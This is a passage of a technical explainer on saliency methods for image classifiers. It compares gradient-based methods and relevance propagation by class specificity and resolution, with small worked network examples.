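# Comparing saliency methods for image classifiers by gradient use, class specificity and input resolution

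## What do tables comparing saliency methods record?

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each location in an image for its part in a neural network's output. Engineers use these maps to check image classifiers, the networks that sort photographs into classes such as "boxer" or "tiger cat". When a network labels a photograph "boxer", high scores on the dog are mildly reassuring, while high scores on the lawn mean the network may have learned the wrong thing from its training pictures.

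There are many methods for computing a saliency map, and they often disagree. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Christoph Molnar applied three of them to a photograph of a dog beside a book, after a standard network had classified the image as a greyhound. Two of the maps highlighted the dog and some patches around the book, while the third highlighted only the book. There is no ground truth for what the network relied on, so nobody can check which map is right.

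Papers that propose a new saliency method tend to begin by classifying existing ones, sometimes in a table of ticks. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021; first posted in 2020) compares ten methods in such a table. Its four rows show whether each method uses gradients, whether it propagates relevance, whether its map depends on the class in question, and whether the map reaches the input pixels.

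### From pixels to class scores

The network receives a photograph as a block of numbers. The example in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), is a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer is a convolution, which slides a filter of 5 by 5 by 3 weights across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the colour values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. The filter fits in 28 by 28 positions, so the results form a grid of that size, called a feature map. Six filters produce six feature maps, which together are the input to the next layer. Between convolutions, rectified linear units (ReLUs) turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged.

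A feature map keeps the layout of the image, so a high value in its top left corner means the filter responded to something at the top left of the image. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges and colour contrasts, while deeper filters respond to larger structures such as eyes. The maps also get smaller in deeper layers, largely because pooling layers merge neighbouring cells, so a heatmap taken from a deep layer looks blocky.

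At the end, fully connected layers combine all the remaining values into one number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. In the worked example of Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Chicken is the predicted class. One can still ask which pixels support "cat", and then cat is the target class, the one whose score the map has to explain.

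### The gradient of a logit

The gradient of a logit contains one number per input value, which measures how fast the logit changes with small changes in that value. For example, a classifier with two input pixels and no hidden layers might have a dog logit of $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and a cat logit of $0.2x_1 + 4x_2$. Their gradients are (3, 0.5) and (0.2, 4), so a saliency map would highlight the first pixel for dog and the second for cat.

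Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model of this kind and carried the idea over to deep networks. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure also used to train networks, computes $w$ in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image. The brightest pixels are those where a small change moves the class score most. The map applies only to images close to the one it was computed from, because a ReLU unit whose output is zero passes no change on, and different photographs leave different units at zero.

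They used the logit instead of the probability. For a related technique, which generates a typical image of a class, they explained that a probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. In the chicken example, if the chicken logit drops from 2.2 to 1.0 and nothing else changes, the probability of cat rises from 0.21 to 0.40, even though the cat logit is the same.

### One photograph with a dog and a cat

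The two maps had to differ in the two-pixel classifier, but in real networks they may hardly differ at all. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues showed this in *Grad-CAM* (2016) with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Guided Backpropagation, an older method that modifies the raw gradients to get cleaner pictures, produced nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", with fine detail on both animals. Their own method, Grad-CAM, coloured only the animal they asked for, but on a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells.

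The first pair of maps shows that there are two animals in the picture, but not what made the network predict "boxer". Test photographs with a single object hide this problem, because a map will highlight that object whether or not it is class-specific.

In some applications, images normally contain several classes. *Learning from the Right Regions* (October 2026), a medical imaging paper, describes a training method for scans that may show several abnormalities at once. The method computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality and checks it only against the region marked for that abnormality. This check requires class-specific maps, because a class-blind method would produce the same map for every abnormality.

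Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that a good visual explanation should be "class-discriminative", meaning it locates the target category, and "high-resolution", meaning it captures fine detail. Gur and colleagues include both properties as rows in their table, under other names.

### The table

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image, and FullGrad collects gradient terms from every layer. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of one deep layer. LRP (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation) redistributes the class score backward layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. The LRP column refers to a version that counts only positive contributions, while LRP-αβ gives positive and negative ones separate weights. RAP (Relative Attributing Propagation) also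 separates positive from negative influence. CLRP (Contrastive LRP) and SGLRP (Softmax-Gradient LRP) subtract a map for the other classes from the map for the target class. AGF (Attribution Guided Factorization), the method that Gur and colleagues propose, computes gradients and relevance in parallel.

| | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | LRP | LRP-αβ | FullGrad | Grad-CAM | RAP | CLRP | SGLRP | AGF |
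|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Attribution | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Class specific | | | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Input domain | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

"Attribution" here means relevance propagation, which covers LRP and the methods derived from it. "Input domain" means that the method traces its map back to the input image instead of stopping at a deep layer. The Gradients and Attribution rows describe how a method makes its map, and the other two rows describe the resulting map.

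In the text, Gur and colleagues call LRP, RAP and FullGrad class-agnostic and Grad-CAM class-specific, and they say CLRP and SGLRP separate the classes, which matches the ticks in the table. They support these judgements with a figure much like the boxer and cat example, showing one photograph of two animals and a map for each. The figure omits Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP-αβ. The paper gives weaker support for the blank cells of those three methods, mainly a test that deletes pixels and tracks the network's accuracy.

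The table is part of an argument for a new method, AGF. In the original, the AGF column is headed "Ours" and is the only one with four ticks. The argument is roughly that gradient methods such as Grad-CAM can tell classes apart but only at a deep, coarse layer, while relevance methods work at pixel level but produce the same map for every class, so the two should be combined.

CLRP and SGLRP don't fit that account well, since both already have ticks for Class specific and Input domain. In the table, AGF differs from them only in having a tick for Gradients, which describes what a method uses and has no value to a user in itself. The table has no row for the actual criticism of CLRP and SGLRP, which is that their maps concentrate on edges and separate the object poorly from its background. Gur and colleagues base this criticism on pictures and measurements.

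### Two questions behind the maps

Gur and colleagues distinguish two questions that explanation methods are used to answer: which pixels affect the classification most, and which pixels belong to the predicted class. Suppose a network recognises boxer dogs mainly by the face. Covering the face would sharply lower the boxer score and covering the flank would barely change it, so a map of influence should highlight the face much more than the flank. A map of belonging should highlight the whole dog. If boxers in the training pictures often wore a leash, the leash could also appear in the map of influence, but it should not appear in the map of belonging.

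The AGF paper presents AGF as a way to show which pixels belong to the predicted class, and extends it to any chosen target class. The paper also gives evidence on which pixels influence the prediction, using a pixel-deletion test, while its evidence on belonging comes from a comparison with hand-drawn object outlines.

The paper's conclusion criticizes earlier work for neglecting much of the object's region and focusing on edges. How much weight this criticism carries depends on what the map is for. Missing part of the object is a defect in a map meant to outline it, but might be correct in a map meant to show what drove the classifier's score. The table has no row for a method's purpose, so two methods with identical ticks may be meant to show different things.

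### The same grouping in later work

A later paper, *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025), uses an evolutionary search to tune the settings of LRP and sorts earlier methods in much the same way. It first divides them into model-agnostic methods, which do not depend on the network's architecture, and model-specific ones, which exploit it. Within each group, it separates gradient-based from attribution-based methods. *EVO-LRP* describes Integrated Gradients as gradient-based and "often class-agnostic in practice", and Grad-CAM as gradient-based and class-specific, with a resolution limited by the last convolutional layer. It classes LRP, RAP and AGF as attribution-based, along with DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which are not in the table.

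For the methods they share, this prose account is close to the older table. Gur and colleagues ticked AGF under both Gradients and Attribution, but here it appears under attribution alone. The claims about class specificity are also softer, with qualifiers such as "often" and "may" that a blank table cell cannot express. Zhang and colleagues write that some attribution methods, including standard LRP, "may exhibit" class-agnostic behaviour unless they are designed to be class-aware.

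Other papers group the methods differently. The August 2026 review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* sorts methods related to Grad-CAM into gradient-based, gradient-free, hybrid and high-resolution methods, among other groups. The use of "attribution" is especially inconsistent. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) lists Integrated Gradients as an attribution method because its scores add up to approximately the output, while *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) puts Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM under "gradient-based attribution". Readers can easily misunderstand another paper if they assume it uses the 2020 table's labels in the same way.

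### What a single tick can mean

Some ticks follow from a method's definition. For example, you can tell from SmoothGrad's formula alone whether it uses gradients. Ticks for input domain mostly follow from the definition too, but they also depend on a convention. Software routinely enlarges Grad-CAM's small grid to the size of the photograph, so every pixel gets a value, but Gur and colleagues still leave Grad-CAM's input-domain cell blank because its information comes from a deep layer.

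"Class specific" is a different kind of entry. Almost every method in the table takes the class into account by definition, because the user picks a class and the computation starts from its score. LRP, for instance, starts with the target's logit and zeros for all other classes. The blank cell under LRP therefore records what people saw when they compared maps for particular networks and photographs, such as VGG-19 in the two-animal figure. Another network or another version of the method might give a different result. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) likewise treats class sensitivity as a property to test by experiment.

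An experiment can measure class specificity as a number, but a table of ticks records only a tick or a blank. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) reports the correlation between a method's map for the class with the highest confidence and its map for the class with the lowest. A low correlation means the map changes a lot with the class. Grad-CAM scored around zero or below, Guided Backpropagation did worst, and Integrated Gradients was in between. Anyone filling in a table of ticks therefore has to decide whether to give Integrated Gradients a tick.

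## How do the gradient-based methods make their maps?

The gradient-based methods all start from the derivative of one class's score, which backpropagation computes efficiently. They differ in the layer they differentiate with respect to, the images at which they evaluate the derivative, and how they process the result. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) groups such methods as linear approximations of the network. Plain gradients approximate the network at the input layer, and Grad-CAM does so at the last convolutional layer.

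### A network small enough to work by hand

Two input pixels, two hidden units and two classes are enough to follow most of the calculations:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2)$$

$$S_A = 2h_1 - h_2, \qquad S_B = 2h_2 - h_1$$

For the image (1, 1), both hidden units and both logits equal 3, but the logits of A and B have different gradients. Raising $x_1$ by a small $\delta$ raises $h_1$ by $2\delta$ and $h_2$ by $\delta$, so the logit of A rises by $4\delta - \delta = 3\delta$. Raising $x_2$ by $\delta$ raises $h_1$ by $\delta$ and $h_2$ by $2\delta$, so the logit of A changes by $2\delta - 2\delta = 0$. The gradient of A is therefore (3, 0), and by symmetry the gradient of B is (0, 3).

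The hidden units in this network have no bias, the constant that a unit normally adds to its weighted sum before the ReLU. Several of the methods below give the same map only because these biases are missing.

### Plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues drew the plain gradient map, $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$. They dropped the sign by taking the absolute value for each of a pixel's three colours, then kept the largest, while *AGOP as Explanation* adds up the three absolute values.

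Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white on black, so a positive gradient means that ink at that spot supports the class. In photographs, a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, so the gradient would be negative on a dark ball and positive on a light one, although both are evidence for "ball". Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for photographs by using the gradient's absolute value.

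A well-known weakness of the plain gradient is that it can miss an important input when the network's output has saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map gives the input no importance, even though setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

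### Gradient times input

A simple modification is to multiply each derivative by the pixel's value:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. If the slope stayed constant as pixel $i$ went to zero, removing the pixel would lower the score by exactly this amount. The map therefore estimates how much each pixel contributes to the score, whereas the plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. In the toy network, the two maps are the same for the image (1, 1) because each gradient is multiplied by 1. For the image (2, 1), the gradient of A is still (3, 0), but gradient times input is (6, 0), and the new logit of A is also 6.

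The formula keeps the sign, so a negative entry marks a pixel whose value lowers the score. People often discard the sign when they draw the picture, and Shrikumar and colleagues themselves displayed only the positive part.

Smilkov and colleagues note that when the gradient is multiplied by the image and black is stored as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it. Multiplying can also copy edges from the photograph into the map where the gradient has none, which makes the map look sharper than the information behind it.

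Saturation also remains a problem. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which a small network outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. At (−1, −1) the relevant ReLU is off, so the gradient and its product with the input are zero, even though the inputs have changed the output. To address this, they proposed DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

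### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by also looking at the slope on the way to the image. The user picks a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the software creates a series of images that fade from black to the photograph, computes the gradient of the class score at each one, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the black baseline. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

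This match holds for every network that is differentiable almost everywhere, and the property is known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that the slopes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. It can also be used to check whether there are enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. *AGOP as Explanation* uses 50 steps, so the method takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

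In the original paper, $F$ is an output between 0 and 1. For photographs, it is the softmax score of the top class, which also depends on the other classes' logits. Later work often uses the logit instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts all the methods in one notation, defines the function as the logit for problems with several classes.

#### The toy network again

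Integrated Gradients, applied to the toy network's logits with a zero baseline, gives the maps (3, 0) for A and (0, 3) for B, the same as the plain gradient. Because the network has no biases, dimming the image to a fraction $\alpha$ of its brightness multiplies the weighted sum in every hidden unit by $\alpha$. No sum changes sign, so every ReLU that is on stays on. The gradient is therefore the same at every point of the path, and averaging leaves it unchanged.

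Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that if scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$, then Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by $k$. Networks built from ReLUs, pooling and bias-free layers have $k = 1$, so one backward pass computes Integrated Gradients exactly. Hesse and colleagues recommend removing the biases for this reason, and report that doing so reduces accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried.

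Ordinary networks have biases, and a single bias is enough to make the methods' maps differ. Suppose the first hidden unit has a bias of −1, so that $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At (1, 1) the logit of A drops to 1, but its gradient is still (3, 0). On the path from black, however, $h_1$ is now off for the first third, where the gradient of A is (−1, −2), coming from $h_2$ alone. For the other two thirds the gradient is (3, 0). The average, which is also the Integrated Gradients map, is about (1.67, −0.67). These scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the second pixel now has a negative score, although changing it slightly at (1, 1) would not affect the logit of A.

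Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, regard this kind of result as a defect. Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At (4, 4), Integrated Gradients scores the inputs 10 and 6, so $x_1$ seems more important. At (1.5, 1.5), the scores are 2.5 and 3.5, so $x_2$ does. Yet at both points the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The scores correctly account for how the output built up from zero, and they mislead only if the map is meant to show what a small change to the current input would do.

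#### The choice of baseline

Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero, which brings back the black-ball problem. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output score is near zero. An image of pure noise would also qualify, but they expected black to show edges more cleanly.

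The choice of baseline matters quite a lot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) rates maps for 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a score where higher is better. On the same network and photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. One remedy is Expected Gradients, which averages the maps over many baselines, typically drawn from the training data. This makes the maps more stable, according to *FRInGe* (2026), but the user still has to choose the set of baselines.

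The straight path is also a choice, since any path from baseline to image gives scores that add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four new sets of requirements that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

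Integrated Gradients keeps the sign of each pixel's score. On a photograph of a retina, Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive scores green and negative scores red. Lesions had positive scores at their edges and negative scores inside, a difference that a map of absolute values would have hidden.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and tested this by moving a photograph slightly in a random direction. The start and end images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. An average over nearby images should then be more informative than the value at one of them:

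$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The software makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes the gradient of the target logit with respect to each copy's pixels, and averages the gradients. It uses no baseline and does not multiply by the image, although users can add the multiplication or smooth an Integrated Gradients map in the same way.

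Judging the results by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies. In the toy network, a little noise around (1, 1) leaves both hidden units on, so every copy has the same gradient and SmoothGrad also returns (3, 0) and (0, 3).

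SmoothGrad's scores depend on when the software takes absolute values. The formula above averages signed gradients, so a derivative of +2 in one copy and −2 in another cancel to 0. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the same pixel scores 2. Both versions are called SmoothGrad. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies. The average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed network. It is large wherever the derivatives are large, even if their signs differ between copies.

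The noise added for smoothing can push pixels beyond the range of values that a real image can have, producing copies of a kind the network never saw in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range copies.

### FullGrad

FullGrad starts from the argument that a single map has too few entries to represent both the weights and the bias of a linear classifier. For an image with $D$ pixels, the classifier $w^T x + b$ has $D + 1$ parameters, but a map has only $D$ entries. Leaving out the bias hardly matters in a linear model, but every unit in a deep network has its own bias, and these biases help determine which ReLUs are on. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, in general, no saliency map can both account for the whole output and depend only on the linear function that applies around the image. Plain gradients fail to account for the output,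 while Integrated Gradients accounts for it but also depends on other linear pieces along the path.

Their solution was to stop attributing the whole logit to the pixels. For a ReLU network without biases, the logit equals the sum of gradient times input. By the scaling property described earlier, brightening the image by a small fraction $\epsilon$ raises the logit by the same fraction. The gradient gives this increase as $\epsilon$ times the sum, so the sum must equal the logit. Sarpong and Commey list gradient times input as complete only for linear models, but it is also complete for these networks.

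When there are biases, the network can treat them as extra inputs, and each contributes its own gradient times its own value:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_j}$$

In the toy network with the bias of −1, the pixels contribute 3 for A and the bias contributes $2 \times (-1) = -2$, giving the logit of 1. For B, the pixels contribute 3 and the bias contributes $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, giving 4. Integrated Gradients had to spread the −2 for A over the two pixels, which changed (3, 0) to (1.67, −0.67). The full-gradient decomposition leaves the pixels at (3, 0) and lists the −2 separately. It is complete and needs no baseline. In practical networks, the biases include constants from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these constants are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

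#### From the decomposition to a picture

A list of pixel terms and bias terms is not yet a heatmap. In a convolutional layer, though, a filter applies the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a grid just like its feature map. FullGrad adds up these grids:

$$\mathrm{FullGrad}_c(x) = \psi\!\left(x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right) + \sum_{l} \sum_{k} \psi\!\left(G^{c}_{l,k}\right)$$

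Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $G^{c}_{l,k}$ is the grid of bias terms for channel $k$ in layer $l$. The function $\psi$ prepares each grid for display by taking absolute values, rescaling them to between 0 and 1, and enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph.

Each of these operations breaks completeness. If a grid contains +2 in one place and −2 in another, the two values add nothing to the logit together, but taking absolute values makes both places bright. Each channel is rescaled separately, so a channel whose largest term is 0.01 ends up as bright as one whose largest term is 10. Enlarging a small grid copies its values over many pixels, so deep layers add more to the total than before. The map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

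Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the heatmap is an approximation. They chose this $\psi$ because it gave the sharpest maps and suited their tests, which measure how well a map finds important regions, regardless of sign. It did poorly on a task that needs the sign, erasing parts of a handwritten 8 to turn it into a 3. A version that only enlarges the grids did much better on that task but worse on the main tests. Sarpong and Commey's survey lists FullGrad as complete, but only the decomposition is complete, not the heatmap.

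### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does not differentiate with respect to the pixels at all. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, normally the last, and differentiates the target logit with respect to their cells. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because its units respond to parts of objects and still have a position in the image, which the fully connected layers after it lose. The gradients then serve as weights:

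$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

For each feature map, the method averages the gradient over all $Z$ cells to get its weight. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero. In their version of the formula, Gur and colleagues sum over cells instead and divide by the number of channels, which changes only the overall brightness of the final map.

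Suppose one feature map responds to dog faces and has the values (4, 0) at two places, and another responds to cat ears and has (0, 4). If the weights for "dog" are 1 and −0.5, the weighted sum is (4, −2), and the final ReLU turns it into (4, 0). If the weights for "cat" are −0.5 and 1, the sum is (−2, 4) and the map is (0, 4). Only the weights differ between the two classes.

Grad-CAM's ReLU removes the regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that these regions probably belong to other categories. When they left the ReLU out, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the requested class and were worse at locating objects. Taking the absolute value instead of applying the ReLU would show evidence for and against the class as if they were the same.

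Averaging the gradient can make Grad-CAM return the same map for different classes, as it does in the toy network. The hidden layer there is a small convolution that slides a filter with weights 1, 2, 1 along the two pixels, with zeros beyond the edges. So $h_1$ and $h_2$ are two cells of one feature map with the values (3, 3). The gradient of A with respect to these cells is (2, −1), and the gradient of B is (−1, 2). Both average to 0.5, so Grad-CAM returns (1.5, 1.5) for either class.

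HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient. In the toy case, this gives (6, −3) for A and (−3, 6) for B, and each pair sums to the logit of 3. Sarpong and Commey say HiResCAM corrects a known failure of Grad-CAM but produces somewhat less smooth maps. The toy case is extreme because it has only one feature map, so Grad-CAM can change the map's brightness but not its shape. A real network has hundreds of feature maps in its last convolutional layer, and the class affects how Grad-CAM mixes them.

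### Where the target class enters

All six formulas contain the target class's score, so choosing another class changes the derivatives used to build the map. The table shows the maps for the original toy network, without biases, at the image (1, 1).

| Method | Derivative taken with respect to | Sign in the finished map | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pixels | Usually dropped | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
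| Gradient times input | Pixels | Kept | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixels, along a path | Kept | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| SmoothGrad | Pixels of noisy copies | Depends on the version | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| FullGrad | Pixels and biases | Dropped | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Grad-CAM | Cells of one layer's feature maps | Positive part only | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

In this network, every method except Grad-CAM separates the two classes perfectly. The "Class specific" row in the table by Gur and colleagues shows the opposite for Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and FullGrad.

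## How do LRP and RAP pass relevance back to the pixels?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the target class's logit among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's portion among its inputs, and so on down to the pixels. A unit's portion is called its relevance, and the pixels' portions form the saliency map.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined LRP by a set of constraints instead of a single formula. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the total relevance to be the same in every layer:

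$$S_c = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. The scores from Integrated Gradients also add up to a known total, a property called completeness, but only at the pixels.

Conservation alone does little to determine where the relevance should go. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that it is satisfied both by a map that spreads the logit evenly over all pixels and by one that puts the whole logit on the first pixel. How an LRP map distributes relevance therefore depends almost entirely on the rule for dividing a unit's relevance among its inputs.

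### The basic rule

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed when the network classified the image. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and the weight from it to unit $j$ is $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

In the toy network at (1, 1), both hidden units equal 3, and the logit of A is $2 \times 3 - 3 = 3$. To explain A, the method assigns a relevance of 3 to A's output unit and 0 to B's. The first hidden unit contributed 6 and the second −3, so their shares of the logit are 6/3 and −3/3, and the hidden layer receives (6, −3). The second unit's share is negative because that unit lowered the logit.

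The next step divides these two amounts among the pixels. Two thirds of the first hidden unit's input came from the first pixel and one third from the second, so its 6 splits into (4, 2). The proportions are reversed for the second hidden unit, so its −3 splits into (−1, −2). The two pairs sum to (3, 0), which again totals 3. For B, the hidden layer receives (−3, 6) and the pixels receive (0, 3).

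These are the same maps that gradient times input gave, and the two methods agree for ReLU networks in general. Bach and colleagues interpret positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. *"What is relevant in a text document?"* applies LRP to text, running it separately for every possible target class and scoring each input as for or against that class.

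Biases complicate conservation. With the earlier bias of −1 on the first hidden unit, the logit of A is 1 and the hidden layer receives (4, −3). Bach and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, so the first unit divides its 4 by its activation of 2, although its two pixels contributed 3. The pixels receive (3, 0) and the bias receives the remaining −2, as in FullGrad's decomposition. Leaving the bias out of the denominator instead gives the pixels (1.67, −0.67), which adds up to the logit and happens to match the earlier Integrated Gradients map.

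### Rules that limit or drop negative contributions

The basic rule becomes unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, so the two shares are 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant with the same sign:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}$$

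With $\varepsilon = 1$, the shares in this example shrink to about 9.1 and −9, but the constant also absorbs relevance. In the toy network, with the same $\varepsilon$, only three quarters of the relevance passes through each of the two layers, so the map for A is (1.69, 0) instead of (3, 0).

The alpha-beta rule avoids the unstable denominator by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

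$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ is the same for negative contributions. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so $\beta$ has the opposite sign in their 2015 paper. A common choice is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which distributes twice the unit's relevance among the inputs that raised its activation and subtracts an amount equal to its relevance from the inputs that lowered it.

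The condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ conserves relevance only if a unit has both positive and negative inputs. The hidden units of the toy network have only positive inputs, so the formula subtracts nothing. Unless the software treats this case separately, the relevance doubles and the pixel scores for A are (6, 0).

Even when the alpha-beta rule conserves the total, the positive and negative parts can both become large. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive an upper bound on the sum of the positive scores. The bound quadruples with every layer when $\beta = 1$, but when $\beta = 0$ no score is negative, so their sum cannot exceed the starting relevance.

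Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} R_j$$

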